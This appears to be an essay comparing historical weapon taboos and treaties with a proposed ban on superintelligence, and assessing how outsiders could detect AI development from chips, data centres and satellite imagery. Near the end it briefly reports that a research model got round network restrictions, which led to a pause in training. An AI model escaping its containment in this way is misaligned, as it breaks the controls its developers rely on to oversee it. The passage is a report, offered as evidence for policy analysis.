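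Tannenwald traces this change partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and partly to Cold War politics, since the Soviet Union had an obvious interest in stigmatising the weapon its rival relied on. The taboo also came to cover uses that would not cause mass slaughter. It applies even to very small nuclear weapons that could strike troops in a desert, and opposition helped to end projects for digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions.

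The United States may have refrained from using nuclear weapons after 1945 simply because it did not need them. Its survival was not at stake in Korea or Vietnam, and in the 1991 Gulf War it could do comparable damage with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons therefore had little military utility in the Gulf, meaning that they added little to American power beyond what the alternatives offered. Price and Tannenwald answer that American leaders had once seriously considered nuclear use over far smaller interests, and that the taboo itself encouraged the search for alternatives. Armies might not have invested as heavily in precise conventional weapons if they could have used nuclear ones. This second argument is plausible but hard to test, because any lack of utility could then count as an effect of the taboo.

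T. V. Paul, another scholar of nuclear restraint, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word and prefers "tradition of non-use". According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he traces the tradition to the horrendous consequences of nuclear weapons and to self-deterrence, his term for leaders holding back because using the bomb would damage their state's reputation. A tradition leaves leaders free to reconsider in an emergency. The weaker term also fits the fact that several nuclear powers still have plans that allow them to strike first.

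For nuclear weapons, the two accounts nearly always predict the same behaviour. Their predictions would differ for an act that a state could hide, because concern for reputation restrains a state only if the act might be exposed. We can't tell from the nuclear record which kind of restraint a taboo on developing superintelligence would produce, although Paul's account better fits the continued planning for first use.

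### Would the public object?

Researchers have tried to measure the nuclear taboo by asking people what they would support. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think that Using Nuclear Weapons is a Taboo* (2011) explains the idea behind the usual test, which is that changing the costs and benefits of a taboo act should not easily change people's belief that it is wrong.

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave about 750 Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both strikes would kill about the same number of Syrian civilians. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. The researchers concluded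 that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

In the second study, which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 800 Americans read about a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The United States could either march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. About 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike if the president had already ordered it, even with two million deaths. Of those who supported it, 84 per cent held Iran's leaders morally responsible, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

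Sagan and Valentino designed this scenario to resemble Truman's choice in 1945. Americans' views of that choice changed a good deal between 1945 and 2015, according to polls compared by War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. The share who would have dropped no atomic bombs on Japan rose from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, and the share who wished that Truman had quickly used many more fell from 22.7 to 2.9 per cent. Americans apparently became more averse to the bombing of Japan but still did not rule out using nuclear weapons again.

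Critics say the experiments are unrealistic. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. In a real crisis, generals, diplomats and allied governments would also speak up. Washington Monthly notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff offered no opinion in the Iran scenario, though foreign policy experts would probably denounce such a strike as soon as anyone seriously suggested it.

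The wording of the question also matters. A UMass Amherst survey found that 83 per cent of Americans think it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians. This is hard to reconcile with the Iran result unless many people support the rule in general but drop it when American soldiers' lives are at stake, in which case it is hardly a taboo.

The weakness also appears outside the United States and when people judge a foreign government. American planners in 1950 expected foreigners to react more harshly than Americans to American use of the bomb (Schwartz 2024). Later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied the country that launched the attack. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and respondents were no more hostile to use by an allied or partner country than by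 their own. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

These surveys weaken the idea that leaders can expect voters to punish them for breaking the taboo. They don't show that leaders themselves lack a taboo, because members of the public don't choose targets. Eisenhower worried about public opinion in 1953, but a president who had read these surveys might worry less. If voters can excuse two million deaths that they know about, it would be risky to assume they would punish their own government for a secret computing project, especially one it described as necessary for defence.

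### Landmines, and what happened when armies wanted them back

Armies had used anti-personnel landmines for decades with little embarrassment when a group of charities formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Without needing to reveal any secret, the campaigners changed what people pictured when they heard the word "mine", from a soldier defending a position to a farmer or child who had lost a leg years after the war ended. Surgeons and mine clearers supplied the evidence, and in January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of international media.

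The campaigners also disputed the military value of mines. The Red Cross commissioned a study by military experts, who found that mines had rarely been decisive, and fifteen retired American commanders publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. The campaign therefore addressed two conditions, visible victims and low military utility.

Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty without waiting for the great powers. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It has no standing inspectors. Members report on their own stocks each year and can ask each other for explanations, while researchers from the campaign publish an independent annual survey. Even with so little inspection, the stigma had considerable success. Open trade in these mines almost stopped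 and recorded casualties fell by more than half by 2013, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the military case for anti-personnel mines. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and Russia, which is not a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, had no obligation to give up its mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and in April Finland's government announced that it planned to leave too. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension or allow a member to leave during a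 war.

The five governments that withdrew gave the required six months' notice, explained their reasons and promised to protect civilians, much as the United States had once explained its need for mines in Korea. They evidently still thought they owed others an explanation, but giving one was enough. Although the UN secretary-general and humanitarian organisations protested, the five governments' NATO allies imposed no penalty that might have made them reconsider.

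Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, partly because its foreign minister thought that weakening the stigma would make mines easier for others to use. So not every government leaves a ban when the weapon seems more useful. The five states that did leave also border Russia, yet they have remained in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Probably the taboo on gas is stronger and gas is also less useful to them than mines, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each explanation matters.

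### What made the taboos hold

The cases suggest seven conditions that help a taboo on a weapon to hold. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Condition | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Low or replaceable military utility | Gas did not suit fast-moving armies. The surveys and the landmine withdrawals show restraint weakening as utility rises. Against this, American forces held back in the Pacific when gas would have helped. | Strong |
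| Observable violation | Gas and nuclear attacks have victims and leave traces, so other states could react. Nobody knows of a taboo holding where violations were invisible, but such a taboo would be hard to recognise. | Moderate, with little direct testing |
| Bright line | "No gas" and "no nuclear weapons" were easier to agree on than limits on amounts or targets. Disputes over tear gas arose where the line blurred. | Moderate |
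| Retaliation in kind | Gas users chose victims who could not reply. But the United States also spared non-nuclear enemies, and retaliation failed to prevent the bombing of cities. | Strong for gas, mixed elsewhere |
| Visible victims | Photographs and survivors were central to the landmine campaign and also strengthened feeling against nuclear weapons. The first ban on gas shells came before there were any victims. | Moderate for creating stigma, weaker for keeping it |
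| Small civilian stake | States could give up gas warfare and keep their chemical industries. Hardly any business depended on landmines. | Plausible, but the cases hardly vary |
| Few capable actors | Few states could build nuclear weapons, but many could make gas or mines, and most of those still refrained. | Weak |

There are too few weapons to compare to know how much each condition contributes, and the conditions also affect each other. For example, an army that regards a weapon as shameful will spend less on making it useful, and visible victims make violations easier to prove. The landmine case is the clearest evidence that utility matters, because the weapon, the treaty and the governments stayed the same while the threat changed.

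The historical record is also biased, because historians write more about weapons that armies built than about those that were proposed and then abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Restraint may therefore be more common than the famous cases suggest, though some of the abandoned weapons were probably just not very good.

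### From banning use to banning development

The taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons concern use, while the main proposals for superintelligence concern development. Governments have tried to extend both taboos to earlier stages, such as making or acquiring the weapons, and they added inspection when they did. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and stockpiling chemical weapons, and its members accept international inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. The Ottawa Treaty bans producing and stockpiling landmines with far less inspection, but a secret store of landmines would not let a state dominate its rivals. Closer precedents for superintelligence are the treaty on biological weapons, which banned development without inspection, and, in a different way, the taboo on human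 cloning.

Retaliation in kind also works differently at the development stage. Answering a gas attack with gas harms the attacker, while a state that answers a rival's superintelligence project by starting its own enters a race. The rival may dislike that, but if it expected a race anyway, the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

### One comparison with AI

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons, which he treats as one group. He uses eight dimensions: strategic value, how easily civilian and military work can be separated, verification, reputational costs, entry barriers, substitutes, time to act, and whether economic and military incentives point the same way. He rates AI worst on all eight and concludes that restraining it is structurally harder than any earlier case of arms control. He calls the paper a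 preliminary working paper and discloses that he wrote it with AI assistance.

The score of eight out of eight overstates the case, partly because four of the criteria (strategic value, separability, substitutes and the convergence of incentives) largely reflect the same fact, that AI is useful for almost everything. Dasdan also rates chemical and biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, even though he cites research on how failures of verification undermined the biological weapons treaty. By contrast, he rates AI development as unobservable because it happens in software, although frontier developers need large data centres and scarce chips. He discusses chips and electricity elsewhere in the paper, but as controls that will erode or that states can evade.

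His treatment of reputation is a particular problem when applied to taboos. He counts the prestige of leading in AI as a reason to expect less restraint. But Sweden and Switzerland once expected to acquire nuclear arsenals as modern states, and that attitude changed. Campaigners hope for a similar change with superintelligence, and AI's current prestige shows how far they have to go without showing that they will fail.

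Dasdan's main empirical example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years. The example illustrates how quickly armies adopt a useful weapon during a war, but it provides little evidence about whether a taboo would have stopped them, because no taboo on drones existed.

Dasdan's point about substitutes is stronger. Armies that gave up gas still had shells and bombs, and the states that gave up landmines thought for a time that they could manage without them. He thinks AI has no substitute in the economy or in war, and that a state that held back would fall irreversibly behind. That may be true of AI in general, but the October 2025 statement would forbid only superintelligence and leave existing systems in use, so the AI that states already have might serve as a substitute.

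## What happened when biological weapons were banned without inspection?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest precedent for banning the development of superintelligence without inspection. States had already promised in the Geneva Protocol not to use germ weapons. In the Convention they also promised never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire them, although much of that work looks like ordinary medical research. The Convention has 189 member states, and no independent body checks on them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Both superpowers signed in 1972. The United States had already given up its germ weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

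### What states promised

The Convention bans any biological agent or toxin, rather than a fixed list, when its type or quantity has no peaceful or protective justification. A vaccine company can therefore grow anthrax, and an army can keep some to test its masks. The same bacteria become illegal when someone intends to put them in a bomb, and an outsider can't tell what someone intends by looking at the bacteria.

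Britain proposed the treaty, and its draft included a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators took both out, as Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there.

### The American renunciation

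By the late 1960s the US Army had a working arsenal of biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, which the army had loaded into bomblets and spray tanks. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and do only defensive research. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 while journalists watched, and the government converted the laboratories to other uses.

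Nixon's decision followed a six-month review, which concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Trials at sea had suggested that the weapons could work, but they acted slowly and depended on the weather. The country also already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

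Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign. Revulsion against germ warfare made the decision popular, but the United States was giving up weapons its generals could do without. It therefore didn't need to know what the Soviet Union was doing, because a Soviet germ arsenal would not have cancelled out American nuclear missiles.

### Biopreparat

Leitenberg reports that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of the country's existing programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed.

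*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. He apparently thought the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's germ weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it was ineffective, and unnecessary now that the country had more nuclear weapons. He could now argue that genetic engineering might produce antibiotic-resistant plague or a deadlier form of smallpox.

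Some officers in Moscow, like officials in Washington, doubted that germ weapons were useful, but the Moscow officers lost the argument. Scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and Leitenberg said that planners may have meant to use the weapons against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or to offset China's advantage in numbers, but the scientists lacked the clearance to know for certain. Zilinskas also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as a reason for the decision, which is some evidence that the lack of inspection mattered.

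The Soviet Union used a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover for its biological weapons programme. A secret 1971 edict ordered its creation, and it started work over the next few years. It made real drugs and vaccines while its managers reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. A visitor could have spent a day in many of its buildings without seeing anything incriminating.

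Biopreparat was the largest part of a programme that also involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if war seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tonnes of germ agents within a year. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Alibek, who was one of its senior managers, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution played a role, including the Academy of Sciences and the KGB, the Soviet security service.

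### Why suspicion did not become proof

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

Emigrants brought rumours of the outbreak to the West within months, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. The story about meat was believable because people can catch anthrax from infected livestock. To disprove it, investigators would have needed autopsy results and a map of where the victims had been, but the city was closed to foreigners. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up germ weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in 1986 and found their account plausible.

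American officials also weakened their own case. In 1981 they accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins over villages in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists then argued that the yellow spots on the leaves there were bee droppings. After that, accusations about Sverdlovsk were easier to dismiss as Cold War propaganda.

The first solid evidence about the whole Soviet programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates his defection to October and Zilinskas to March.) By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty since it took effect in 1975. Pasechnik could explain the purpose of the work inside suspicious buildings that satellites could only photograph from outside.

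Even then, the Soviet Union lost little standing. The British and American governments complained privately in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials raised the weapons programme with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, by Leitenberg's count. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. Western leaders probably did not go public because they wanted his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms. Violating a taboo can damage a state's standing only if those who discover the violation are willing to disclose it publicly.

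Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He also conceded that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, where he had been party chief at the time. Meselson was then able to take a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had breathed the spores in.

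Ken Alibek, the author of *Biohazard*, defected later that year. In September 1992, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but the talks on arranging visits collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, the Russian government has gone back to claiming that all the Soviet work was defensive.

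### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Every former weapons scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one too. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them because they had no way to check.

The United States had been unusually open about its disarmament. In August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visit a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, but he complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet officials who wanted to stay suspicious could always say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the former site could not disprove.

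American agencies had also encouraged this suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials at the White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of the year. Leitenberg doubts that it affected the Soviet decision. His interviews suggest that it did, but the deception doesn't appear in the Central Committee documents he has seen. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found such a programme, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped.

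If they are right, the leadership did not start the programme because it feared American cheating. The false belief still helped it recruit scientists and keep them at work. Many people find it repugnant to make plague more infectious, but they may do it if they think the enemy is doing the same. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet team, and he later said the tour convinced him there was no American programme. Without inspection, a government can go on justifying its programme for decades by claiming that the enemy has one.

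### Did the taboo work?

Some campaigners against dangerous AI regard the ban on biological weapons as a success. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told VentureBeat that both superpowers were stockpiling germ weapons in the late 1960s and that the world could have had "a horrible future" but didn't. He said people now associate biology with cures, scientists find weapons work disgusting, and nobody could raise venture capital for it. In his view, "what's really key is the stigma by itself". He was arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the argument would also apply to superintelligence.

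Tegmark is right about biologists and investors who are free to choose their work. Hardly any university department or company would advertise a germ weapons project. Governments also respect the norm in public. Even the Soviet Union always claimed to be complying, and no state has openly used germ weapons in war since the treaty. But stigma doesn't fully explain this restraint, because governments have many other reasons to avoid a weapon that is hard to control.

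His account of the superpowers holds for only one of them. The Soviet Union built most of its programme after it signed the Convention, using scientists who had grown up in the same scientific culture of healing as scientists elsewhere. Other countries cheated too. South Africa joined the Convention in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, also built germ weapons. UN inspectors did get Iraq to admit this, but it took them four years after the 1991 Gulf War, even with very wide powers.

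These cases show that stigma and a treaty do not stop a government that wants biological weapons and can keep them secret. They don't show that the ban caused the Soviet programme, which the leadership had approved before signing, or that most other members are cheating. It is impossible to say how many members would have built biological weapons without the taboo. The treaty's record may also look better than it is, because a programme that stayed secret would not be counted.

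### The attempts to add inspection

The revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspectors. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat, because illegal work is easy to disguise as legal work, and that they would expose defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters thought even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

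That September, *The New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects, including a plan to make anthrax that might defeat vaccines so that the government could test its own vaccine against it. American officials said the work was defensive and legal. They may well have been right, but foreign inspectors who came across the work would have had to take their word for it.

Negotiations on verification have largely stalled since 2001, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Some specialists now suspect that true verification is impossible, because the same equipment can make a treatment or a weapon. Accusations have also become a diplomatic tool. In 2022, for example, Russia took its claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, which declined to investigate.

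President Trump surprised the specialists on 23 September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his government would enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the problem but saw a chance to draw the United States back into the discussion.

Little has come of it. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a report in The Trench by a long-time observer of the treaty meetings, describes the one substantial follow-up, a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, suggested that AI could flag worrying research, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help governments fill in their voluntary reports. He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper, and Russia blocked the agenda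 of the official meeting held that day. AI might help analysts sift publications and shipping records, but it can't examine a laboratory that a government keeps closed.

More than fifty years after the Convention was signed, its members are still discussing whether to begin designing an inspection system. A working group of member states has been negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention, and one idea in its draft report is to set up another group to develop verification measures. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports that the August 2026 session made some progress on a scientific advisory mechanism, but that members still disagreed about controls on trade in biological materials. Five days of negotiation remained before a December deadline. Even if the working group finishes on time, it can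 only make recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

### What carries over to AI

AI would pose many of the same difficulties. Forbidden and permitted work use the same tools, companies have trade secrets to protect, and a government can tell its engineers that the other side is cheating. The Soviet case also suggests that outsiders may have to wait for a defector to learn of a violation. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, which would probably be far too late for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

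A ban on superintelligence would have two advantages over the ban on biological weapons. Frontier AI needs large data centres and scarce chips, whereas a germ weapons laboratory can fit inside a vaccine plant. AI engineers, at least in democracies, can also move between companies and talk to journalists more freely than Soviet weapons scientists could.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing germ weapons, but the Soviet Union never used them in war, perhaps because of the older taboo on use and certainly with American nuclear weapons in mind. If building one superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint in using it could not prevent that catastrophe, and a ban that worked only as well as the convention would fail.

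Superintelligence differs from biological weapons most in how much military value governments expect from it. Soviet leaders broke the treaty for weapons that their planned bombers could not have carried any farther into the United States than Alaska. Many governments expect far more from superintelligence, including a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They would have a stronger motive to cheat than the Soviet Union had, and would find it harder to stop, as Nixon did, without knowing whether their rivals had stopped. Nixon could accept the risk that the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons, but a president who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power could not accept the risk that China was still developing it.

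Campaigners can answer that nobody gains an advantage from an AI system that nobody can control. Nixon gave much the same reason for renouncing germ weapons. But Soviet planners also knew that germ weapons could spread out of control, and they treated this as a technical problem. The scientists conjectured that the planners would have attacked China with diseases that don't pass easily from person to person, rather than with contagious ones such as smallpox, which might have spread to neighbouring countries.

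## How much of AI development can outsiders see?

The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for so long partly because many of its buildings also made vaccines. A secret AI project could be even harder to spot. Training happens inside a building and leaves no victims or fallout. The developer can copy the finished weights elsewhere and never release them. A government that could build superintelligence this way would not have to fear punishment or disgrace, because nobody would know about it.

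*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies. Public criticism often makes a company improve an AI system after it is released and its problems become visible, but outsiders have nothing to criticise when only the company's staff use the system. The staff may also be using it to develop its successors faster than outsiders can follow.

The objection is right about the computation itself. But frontier AI also takes many chips, large buildings, a lot of electricity and hundreds of skilled people, and each of these can reveal something about the work to outsiders.

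### Chips and buildings

A government watching a rival would probably start by counting the rival's chips. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose members would track chips, but even without one, a government can use manufacturers' accounts, export licences and customs records to estimate how many a rival has bought. Learning where the chips went is harder, because owners resell them, rent them out and sometimes smuggle them. Sales records also reveal less about a country that makes its own chips.

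Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of the world's largest AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the sites it has catalogued held about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch mostly covers large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many chips are in smaller or older ones. But anyone looking for a secret project among those sites would have to check many ordinary businesses.

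Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much satellite images reveal. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using free images from Google Earth and the European Sentinel satellites. The analyst then compared the images with announcements by the developer, Khazna, which had promised 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

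The earliest picture, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the project, and nothing in the picture identifies the site as a data centre. On 15 October Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel picture from the day before confirms this. Although each pixel covers ten metres, the picture shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed soil.

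Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows large areas of bare ground where the foundations should have been. The steel doesn't look nearly finished until August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures better.

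Free satellite pictures were enough to catch Khazna exaggerating its progress, but the analyst knew where to look and the company was not trying to hide anything. According to the study, even a very large data centre may look too much like other industrial buildings for analysts to find it from scratch. Access to public sources can also be restricted. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, a directory entry for a much bigger Emirati project, says that only paying clients can now see exact locations in some Middle Eastern countries because of the geopolitical situation there.

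Outside observation has already restrained an AI company's use of gas turbines, though not its training of AI. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from that October shows 12. Anyone with a photograph could count the turbines because they stand outdoors, but nobody could have counted training runs that way.

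### Measuring the largest sites

Epoch's analysts estimate a data centre's capacity mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling has to match the power supply. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and how much power the computers can draw. To estimate the number of chips, they divide that power by the amount each chip and its supporting equipment needs. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier.

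Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, such estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch had other evidence to compare them with, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. That range makes them look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Epoch had adjusted its model using the same evidence. It estimates that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

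The larger mistakes come from misreading the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognized as unrealistic. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with computers that could draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, a second xAI site in Memphis, followed at 946 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene at 824. A rival that measured only electricity would have wrongly ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2 in computing capacity. The two sites use different chips, and Colossus 2 had the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, compared with about 820,000 for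 New Carlisle.

Errors of this size would matter for a treaty that set exact limits, but less for a taboo. If two governments have both condemned superintelligence, each mainly wants to know whether the other is trying to build it, and even a perfect measurement of the other's capacity would not show that.

### One site, two possible uses

Outsiders can often estimate a site's capacity, meaning how much computing it could do, but they rarely know its activity, meaning what it actually does. The Omaha data centre is a good example because Epoch AI's cooling estimate was so accurate there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's computing power at 237 megawatts, its capacity at 199,000 H100s and its cost at $9 billion. It names Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user, but marks this as "speculative".

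If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could perform about 10²⁰ a second. A training run there would reach the MIRI draft's limit in less than three hours, the American bill's threshold in a little over a day, and Aguirre's much higher cap in almost four months. These times assume that all the chips can work together on one run, which may not be true at a site with several generations of chips.

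A data center's buildings, cooling towers and power lines would look the same to a rival whether the site was running an existing model for users or training a more capable one, though other traces might differ.

| Trace | Serving users | Training a successor | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Tends to rise and fall with users' waking hours | Tends to stay high for weeks, with sudden drops when a run stops | The power company |
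| Data traffic | Constant exchanges with many customers | Much less traffic with customers | Network operators, intelligence agencies |
| Service to customers | Improves as the company adds chips | May stay slow or limited even though the company has more chips | Customers, competitors |
| Company accounts | Revenue rises along with computing costs | Costs rise first, and revenue may never follow | Investors, if the accounts are detailed enough |
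| Staff knowledge | Engineers keep a known product running | Researchers follow the progress of an unknown one | Colleagues, journalists, spies |

None of these traces is conclusive. In later rounds of training, the system attempts tasks and produces answers, which takes much the same computation as serving customers. A company can also serve customers by day and do research at night. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that heat-sensing satellites could help, and one with a resolution of 3.5 metres went into orbit in March 2026. It might show how heavily a site is being used, but not what for, because training and serving customers both produce heat.

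OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of its research models got round network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The dates come from OpenAI, and ordinary satellite photographs of its data centres would not have shown the pause.

### Publications, products and people

Outsiders learn about AI development mostly from what developers publish, sell or give away. Job advertisements can show that a company is building up a team, and scientific papers show what its researchers are working on. Outsiders can also learn from a sudden silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. But AI companies already keep many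 of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so further silence would not stand out.

Released products show the minimum a developer can do, but it may have much more capable models that it hasn't released. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

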